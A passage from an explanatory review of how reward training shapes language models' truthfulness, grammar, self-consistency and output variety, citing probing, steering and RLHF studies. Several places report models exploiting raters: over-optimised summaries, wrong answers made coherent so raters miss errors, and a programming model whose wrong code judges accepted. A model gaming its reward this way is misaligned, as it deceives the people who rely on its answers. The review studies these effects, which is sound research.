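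Xu and colleagues then set this 1% of activations to zero in a model trained with verifiable rewards, testing four layers one at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, whereas zeroing randomly chosen activations left it at 74.6%. They also tested one of these layers on factual questions, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.0 on another. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may simply be unusually large ones. The drop in mathematics accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its chance of success.

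Neither study shows whether a chatbot trained on human ratings predicts those ratings internally. Finding out would require examples where the answer raters approve of isn't the true one, as with the picture placed in front of the vault camera. If raters are right in every example, a probe trained to detect truth could be detecting expected approval instead and get the same test scores.

### Is truth decodable, and do answers depend on it?

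Researchers can decode from a model's internal activations whether a short statement of a well-known fact is true. This also works for negated statements if they look beyond the early layers. The evidence is weaker for text the model wrote itself and for statements that take several steps to check. Researchers can often get much of the same information from the model's output by asking it to choose between options or by adjusting the decision threshold.

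Whether answers depend on this information varies with the task. Patching gave good evidence that they do for negated statements, because copying activations from a fine-tuned model to a base model also transferred the ability to answer correctly. Steering gave weaker evidence. In the fine-tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, steering along the truth direction moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.36 and 1.07 respectively, more than steering along control directions did. In the base versions, it had no clear effect. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, since the steering was applied where the model was already forming its answer.

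Ying and colleagues tested steering on ordinary factual questions, using Llama 8B and 1,024 items from SimpleQA. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds by only 1.05. The general truth direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, and the direction for sycophantic answers lowered them by more. Steering had almost no effect where the model already favoured the wrong answer. A direction that detects many kinds of falsehood may therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't determine the model's answers.

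## Grammar, coherence and logical consistency

Sentences can be grammatical, and answers can be consistent with each other, even when they are false. As with truth, we can ask whether researchers can decode grammaticality and consistency from a model, whether the model's output depends on them, and whether training rewarded them.

### What a sentence's probability reveals about its grammar

The usual test of a model's grammar uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

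The comparison has to be this narrow because a sentence's probability depends on much more than its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this with a simple account of how people produce text. A writer chooses a message m with probability P(m) and usually expresses it correctly, but makes an error with a small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, then approximately

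P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular error) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

When we divide the probability of the correct sentence by that of the incorrect one, the probability of the message cancels, so the correct sentence is K/ε times as probable. If ε is 1% and K is 10, "The moon emerges" is 1,000 times as probable as "The moon emerge".

"The moons emerge" is grammatical but describes something nobody sees on Earth. If people write about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several, and make the agreement error in "The moon emerge" once in 1,000 times, the ungrammatical sentence is about five times as probable as the grammatical one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also gave "The moon emerge" the higher probability. This isn't a failure of grammar, because the two sentences express different messages.

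A sentence's probability also depends on its length. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but a correct sentence with nine more words will usually be less probable. If each extra word has a probability of one in ten, the nine words lower the longer sentence's probability by a factor of a billion. Researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens to reduce this effect.

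Some linguists object to testing models on minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence on its own. They argue that a model that knew grammar should have a probability threshold that separates good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts no such threshold, because messages vary so much in probability. They confirmed this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and also found that the differences in probability within pairs matched people's judgments of how acceptable the sentences were. This is a good defence of minimal pairs, but it leaves open whether models represent grammaticality separately from probability.

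### Decoding grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that people had judged grammatical or ungrammatical. In six base models, the probe separated the two groups better than the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences did.

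They also tested pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one was plausible, such as "The chef cut the onion" and "The onion cut the chef". The probe did worse than probability on these pairs. A probe that only detected unlikely text should have done about as well as probability on both tests, so the two results together are better evidence that the probe detects grammar than a high score on the grammar test alone.

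The probe, trained only on English, also worked to some extent in other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, it had an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, where probability had 0.66, and 0.65 on Russian sentences, where probability had 0.47. The probe's scores are well below those of truth probes on simple statements about cities. For Dutch minimal pairs, comparing probabilities was slightly more accurate than using the probe (86% against 84%).

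Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe was a direction, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. As a control, they fitted probes just before the word where the error appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so a probe at "dogs" should fail. The control probes did fail, scoring within three percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels. At later positions, the direction carried over to many other kinds of grammatical error and, to a lesser degree, to other languages. Plausibility and similar properties couldn't fully explain the direction.

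Some evidence also suggests that models use this kind of information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews experiments on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. When researchers altered BERT's internal information about where a relative clause ends, its choice between singular and plural verbs changed as English grammar predicts. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* describes networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Researchers could decode both how deeply the brackets were nested and which one had to close next, but interventions showed that these signals affected the output differently.

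### Where fluency comes from

The models in both probing studies had been trained only to predict text, so they learned grammar without any ratings. The KL penalty helps preserve their grammar during reward training. It protects grammar much better than truth, because the starting model gives garbled text a tiny probability but may give a false birthday as high a probability as the real one.

Suppose the starting model gives a garbled answer a probability a trillion times lower than a fluent one. By the reweighting formula, training makes them equally probable only if the garbled answer's reward is higher by β × log(10¹²), or 27.6β. The required difference is 2.8 points at β = 0.1 but only 0.28 points at β = 0.01. A reward model could easily make an error of 0.28 points on text unlike anything it was trained on. If a correct and an incorrect birthday start out equally probable, any higher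 reward for the incorrect one makes it more probable than the correct one after training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RLHF project in which OpenAI saw what happens when the penalty is too weak. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons. With a suitable penalty, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

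The researchers then varied β and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved them, but strong optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The model's other summaries used much the same phrases, with somebody behaving "stubbornly", this "negatively effecting" something, and the writer begging for help.

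These samples came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, so its typical summary was about 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as under the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Here the training damaged the grammar more than the content, the opposite of what happens when a chatbot gives a fluent wrong answer.

The strength of the penalty still matters in newer work. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning β improved the results of ordinary RLHF, but retraining the reward model as the language model changed improved them more. The main experiments measured quality with another reward model, so they don't show how the text read to people. In the recent experiments on persuasion and shopping described earlier, over-optimised answers generally read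 well. The closest recent parallel to the garbled summaries is probably in Wen and colleagues' study, where the trained programming model's wrong programs had unusually tangled logic.

### Do a model's answers agree with one another?

A model can write each answer fluently and still contradict itself from one answer to the next. Probability theory gives precise tests of this. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, and a statement can't be more probable than something that follows from it. A model that gives "It will rain tomorrow" 70% and "It will not rain tomorrow" 60% breaks the first rule, because the total is 130%. If it also gives "It will rain and be windy tomorrow" 80%, it breaks the second, because it has rated rain and wind together as more probable than rain. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic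 Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models break both rules. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's judgments departed from such rules systematically, much as people's do.

How badly a model breaks the rules of probability depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations. The violation was 0.29 when the researchers used the probability of the answer's first token, but 0.12 when the model stated a probability. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a method for extracting probabilities from a model's internal activations. The extracted probabilities were more accurate than the ones the model stated, which suggests that models lose information when they put a judgment into words. The extracted probabilities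 were also coherent, but only because the method forces them to be.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent commercial and open models a harder test. Suppose a model reads a news report and the track record of its source, and says the report is 80% likely to be true. In separate conversations, it says the source is 60% likely to be careful, and that the report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. These answers imply a probability of

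0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

and not 0.80. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, which here is 0.34. Every question also had a correct probability, so Potash could measure error separately:

| Model | Average gap between direct and implied answers | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
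| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

For the two most coherent models, direct answers differed from implied ones by less than two percentage points on average. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's inconsistency came mostly from changes in the wording of the question, so averaging its answers over several versions would help, whereas much of Gemini's persisted across wordings.

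Within each model, answers with large gaps were also less accurate, with an average error two to five times that of answers with small gaps. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong. But two answers can also agree and both be wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap.

### Consistency before and after post-training

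Potash's models have all been through post-training, so we can't use the test to tell whether post-training made them more consistent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' calibration results suggest that post-training made the models they tested less coherent. When models stated a percentage for each of a question's four options, the calibration error was 0.39 in base models and 0.61 in post-trained ones. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the four percentages added up to about 260% before post-training and 340% afterwards, instead of 100%.

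Negation shows the opposite trend. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT models often ignored the word "not". Larger models ignored it more often, and only training to follow instructions reduced the problem. This fits Laubrock's finding that supervised fine-tuning repaired answers to negated statements, and suggests the improvement came from imitating examples rather than from ratings. But the repair is incomplete. In the 2026 benchmark, accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or a separate word, as in "not likely".

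A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave small open models each logical problem in two equivalent forms. A model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent on this test. In one experiment, the share of problems that got the same answer in both forms rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original form and from 59.5% to 52% on the other.

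### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish can fly; a salmon is a fish; so a salmon can fly" is valid despite its false conclusion, while "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid.

Models can represent the correct answer to a logical problem without giving it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation*, Qwen3.5-9B nearly always answered "yes" to short problems, yet a probe separated those whose correct answer was "yes" from the rest with an AUC of 1.00. But on reworded problems, the AUC at one layer fell from 0.98 for chains of length 16 to 0.54 for chains of length 256, which is little better than guessing.

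Such probes may also detect something other than validity. Villuri and colleagues, whose small model answered "yes" to every question, found that much of their probe's signal came from the conclusion alone. A conclusion can sound implausible by itself, so a probe can often guess the label without the premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that the internal directions for validity and plausibility were closely aligned. In a causal test, steering a model along the plausibility direction changed its judgments of validity. Models with more closely aligned directions were also more biased by plausibility in their answers. The answers therefore depend on both properties, which explains why a model may accept the argument about roses.

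A correct final answer can have a similar effect. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to tell valid from invalid solutions. When an invalid solution ended in the right answer, the probes classified it as invalid less than half the time. Even a near-perfect probe can owe its accuracy to something irrelevant. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe identified three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the format of the questions explained all of that accuracy.

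### What reward models check in a solution

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics check that a solution answers the question. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and they were trained on labels of correctness rather than raters' preferences. The researchers removed or altered parts of the input and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the question usually changed the scores least. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones generally changed them more, especially on simple word problems.

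They also had the reward models choose the best of several solutions. These are the average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks, for a strong language model choosing among 16 solutions and a weak one choosing among 8:

| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
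| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, which can lead them to misjudge solutions that misread the question. For example, if Ann has 12 apples and gives away a third of them, a correct solution calculates 12 − 4 = 8, while a mistaken one calculates 12 − 3 = 9. The two solutions are equally coherent when read without the question.

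The claim that removing the question has little effect is too strong. For Qwen, the reward model added only 2.1 points, so no change to its input could have lowered the score much. For Llama, it added 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3 points. Giving the reward model the wrong question eliminated the whole gain, so it clearly did use the question when one was present. Full solutions also often repeat the important facts, so a reward model could infer much of a missing question from them.

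Stiennon and colleagues' reward models were better at detecting false content in well-formed text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves its grammar intact, the larger reward model chose the original summary 97% of the time. The model could compare the summaries with the Reddit post, although some swaps may have been implausible enough to notice without it.

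### Why errors in good form are hard to notice

A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be false. Suppose a model has learned that a poet was born in 1871, when the true year is 1881. It gives the poet's age as 29 in 1900 and 43 when the First World War began. Both ages are ten years too high, but they are consistent with each other. If only one of them had been correct, the two would have conflicted, and a reader might have noticed.

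Human ratings show that coherence is a poor guide to accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues print 37 summaries by people and models, each scored out of 7 for coherence and accuracy. Six lost points for accuracy, but five of them still got full marks for coherence. One of these five, a model's summary about an airline that removed a crying toddler from a plane, scored 7 for coherence and 4 for accuracy. The airline had called its action justified, but the model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified".

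Poor form can be a clue to an error, and rewarding good form can remove the clue without correcting the error. If 40 of 100 wrong answers also contain a contradiction or a garbled sentence, a rater might notice only those 40. In the scoring example used earlier, where a noticed error loses 3 points, a model facing this rater does better to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 37.5%. If training then removes these flaws but leaves the answers wrong, the rater notices no errors, and the model never gains by abstaining.

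Something like this may have happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment with stories, where training made the model's arguments more consistent and judges accepted more of its wrong answers. The arguments also cited more relevant evidence, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from coherence.

Rewarding consistency could likewise make inconsistency a weaker warning sign. Potash's gaps help identify wrong answers in models not trained to reduce those gaps. If a developer rewarded small gaps alone, a model could earn the reward by making its wrong answers agree, or by giving every yes-or-no question a probability of 50%. LawZero, an organisation developing a system called Scientist AI, plans to penalise inconsistent probabilities during training. In theory, its training objective avoids this problem because only the correct probabilities given the evidence minimise that objective.

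## Interestingness and variety

Researchers can check a model's grammar and consistency against rules, but the only standard for interestingness is people's judgments. The most direct test is therefore to compare a model's judgments of what is interesting with people's.

### Interest ratings from people and models

In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked 63 people with college-level mathematics to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty, each from 0 to 100. The 18 problems included "What is 28 + 13?" to catch careless raters. Each person rated 10 of them, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Twelve models rated the same problems 20 times each.

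The researchers averaged the ratings of each problem and measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, the highest being for a model from the French company Mistral. Agreement between two random halves of the human raters was 0.72. Mishra and colleagues treat this as a ceiling, but a model can exceed it, as Mistral's did, because an average over half the people is noisier than the full average that the models had to match.

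The models matched the spread of people's ratings much less well. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model answers 50 every time. The averages agree, but two of the human ratings would each have to move 30 points to match the model's, an average of 20 points per rating. This average is the Wasserstein distance. It was 9.5 points between the two halves of the human raters, 12.4 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and between 15 and 22 for the other models. Some gap is unsurprising, since sampling one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. Pooling the ratings of four models, three of them from Mistral, reduced the distance to 9.1.

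Models and people also differed over what makes a problem interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate the importance of 11 criteria, such as a simple and elegant statement. The contestants' answers covered the range from "not important" to "very important". Most models chose only one or two levels for each criterion in 50 attempts.

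People's interest ratings were only moderately related to their difficulty ratings, whereas most models' interest ratings nearly duplicated their difficulty ratings:

| Rater | R² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| o3 | 0.96 |

For o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, this means a correlation of 0.98. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap because each person rated a problem only once, and random variation weakens correlations between single ratings more than correlations between averages of 20.

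These written judgments don't show whether the models represent interestingness internally. Researchers have trained probes for truth and grammaticality, but there seems to be no comparable work on interestingness. A probe for interestingness would need problems that are equally hard but differ in interest, since otherwise it could succeed by detecting difficulty. All 12 models had been through post-training, so the comparison can't show what ratings contributed.

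Models can write problems that people find interesting, but they are poor at recognizing them. In a follow-up, researchers discarded invalid problems written by three of the models, and 30 people rated the rest. The average rating was about 60 for each model, whether or not its own judgments resembled people's. When models rated the same problems, the best correlation with the human ratings was only 0.34, which could be due to chance.

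### A preference for familiar text

Training on ratings may even work against interest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns a high probability. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

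where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5. But the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case raters have a good reason to prefer it.

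If we put this reward into the reweighting formula, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With γ = 2, the proportions become 78%, 20% and 2%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the first joke comes up 99% of the time.

That last figure is too high because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.03 for the whole joke. γ is then only about 1.3, and the first joke comes up 66% of the time. The data support a bias in this direction, but they don't show that it accounts for most of the lost variety.

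Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun about getting "mugged" every time. When asked instead for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. The researchers argue that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five with probabilities is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text. In creative writing, this method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

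The method may help mostly because a model that writes its answers in one list can avoid repeating itself, rather than because it states probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better than requesting all the answers in one prompt without probabilities. With GPT-4o and a set of simple questions, 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87% with them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

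### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

Training can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no bias towards typical text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, restate the reweighting formula in terms of votes. When raters choose between two answers, training gives each a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

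where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, and the starting model gives both equally often. The raters' odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, which is about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Small majorities have large effects too. If 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, the model uses that word 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. Losing variety can also make a model worse at solving problems. If 60% of raters prefer geometry solutions without coordinates, then at β = 0.1 the model uses coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts, even on a problem that requires them.

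Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts, each with its own constant: β sets how closely the model keeps to its starting habits, and λ sets how spread out its answers are. The probability of an answer is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/λ) × p^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the model in the example gives the two answers 80% and 20% of the time. Ordinary training with β = 1 would produce the same split but also keep the model much closer to its starting behavior.

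Slocum and colleagues tested the method by training Mistral 7B Instruct on the HH-RLHF ratings. After ordinary DPO, the model's very short stories about a doctor kept using the name Dr. Amelia. Raising the temperature made the stories more varied but also introduced non-words and fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning added variety with much less damage. It worked best with λ well below 1, perhaps because some disagreement among raters is error that following the majority filters out.

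### When several answers are equally good

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that under common settings, even perfect training would produce little variety. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, if two answers start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities at any β, so if a program marks two methods correct and one was originally 15 times rarer, it remains so. The title slightly overstates the result, since the paper also identifies values of β that keep several good answers probable.

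Their remedy treats every answer that scores above a chosen threshold as equally good, then adds just enough reward to the rarer ones to make them all equally probable after training. For the method that is 15 times rarer, the bonus at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27 points. In their experiments, this improved both quality and diversity. One risk is that a garbled text gets a very large bonus if the reward model mistakenly scores it above the threshold, because the bonus grows as an answer becomes less probable.

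Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training only to maximise expected reward narrows the range of a model's answers even when their rewards are equal. Each update raises an answer's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average.

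Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6. Training then raises the scores of the two correct answers in proportion to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the more common answer's lead grows.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. With equal rewards, though, it slows sharply as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and training then does little to reinforce either correct answer. A KL penalty would also pull the ratio back towards its starting value. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the answer occurs, which removes the advantage of being common. On a test grid with four equally rewarding regions, ordinary training ended up in one region,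 while the corrected version reached all four.

### Which stage loses variety

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's writing less varied, even before any training on ratings. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of post-trained models. When the researchers trained models themselves, using only supervised fine-tuning, more examples led to less variety.

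Researchers reduced the loss of variety from fine-tuning by adding short notes on each text's topic and content to the pretraining texts. Fine-tuning then taught the model to write answers from such notes without changing how it chose the notes. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and base models.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 through post-training, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. Two of the versions went through the same kinds of training with different data, and the variety of their output changed differently. The loss of variety was in the models' weights and didn't come from the format in which they reason before answering. However, *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the chat format's markers make answers more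 alike, even at high temperatures.

Whether a model has too little variety also depends on what we compare it with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared models with people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question match. For example, if people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, two randomly chosen people agree 38% of the time. If a model gives those options probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, two of its answers match 81.5% of the time, 2.1 times as often.

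Skobelev and colleagues measured this ratio for four small chat models on three large opinion surveys. It was typically between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth. They then had the models write programs and measured how similar the programs' structures were. Two models from Google's Gemma family wrote less varied programs than people did, but two Qwen models wrote more varied ones, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. A post-trained model can therefore also be too varied.

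Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. After training on about 3,000 survey answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human level. Springer and colleagues found instead that more fine-tuning reduces variety, probably because the data differed. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its examples, and survey answers from thousands of people vary more than typical instruction data.

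Prompting can restore variety only if the model can still produce it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With further training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer fitted it. Extra training on recognising the two sides restored much of this ability. The main training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training may do less damage.

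### Citations as a substitute for interest

Some developers try to reward interestingness more directly. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, and another that selects good but rare answers for training. A developer still needs some measure of which unusual answers are worth having, since random text is varied without being interesting.

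In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The best model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders.

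The trained judge also predicted citations well for papers published after its training period (83.1%). Beyond citations, it picked the paper with higher peer-review scores 88.5% of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. The improvement from training persisted when the researchers matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so well-known authors and institutions or fashionable topics don't fully explain it.

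Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train models to propose research ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. In 81.5% of comparisons, a majority of three leading language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to those of the original model. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations still gave a win rate of 73.0%, so much of the gain didn't depend on them. No people judged the ideas in this comparison, and the proposed research wasn't carried out.

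Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how interesting it is. Thousands of people may cite a standard dataset without finding it fascinating, and a surprising result in a small field may get few citations. In one example, the judge favoured a paper about an optimisation algorithm partly because such algorithms stay useful longer than methods for generating data. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it gives little evidence of how interesting a paper is. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers get few citations at first, and that a fuller notion of taste would include recognising distinctive ideas.

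### Rewards fitted to one researcher

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used individual researchers' ratings instead. Two researchers at PhD level and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings, then tested how often it ranked pairs of new ideas in the order that each human researcher preferred:

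| Ratings used for training | Matched first researcher | Matched second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second researcher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two people's tastes overlapped considerably, but ratings from language models were a poor substitute for either person's. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward models trained on the language models' ratings also received a literature review. Even so, this result is a reason for caution about the win rates in Tong and colleagues' study, where language models judged the ideas.

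Gu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write ideas that each reward model scored highly. The first researcher preferred the trained model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. These results are encouraging but weak, since random choices would favor the trained model at least this strongly about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively.

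The reward for taste wasn't enough on its own. The full method also subtracted points for ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or based on invented claims, and used another model to remove promotional wording before scoring. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the full version better than one without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 pairs, but better than one without the taste reward in only 51 of 76.

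## What happens when accuracy or calibration is rewarded

If the training objective causes a model's errors, changing the objective should change the errors. A developer can reward answers that match a known solution, deduct points for mistakes, or reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, instead of rewarding approval. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on small open models, and the errors changed, though not always as intended.

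### Rewarding only correct answers

The simplest reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Tone has no effect on the score, so a false answer gets 0 even if it is persuasive. "I don't know" also gets 0.

The effect appears in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer, three wrong ones and four replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above average and the other seven are each 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages errors and admissions of ignorance equally. If none of the eight answers is correct, they all get the same reward and training changes nothing, so the model doesn't learn to abstain on questions it can't answer.

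In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions. Some were mathematics problems missing a necessary fact, and others were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Training for correctness cut some refusal rates by more than 80%. After training, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three test sets, and most refused 1% or fewer.

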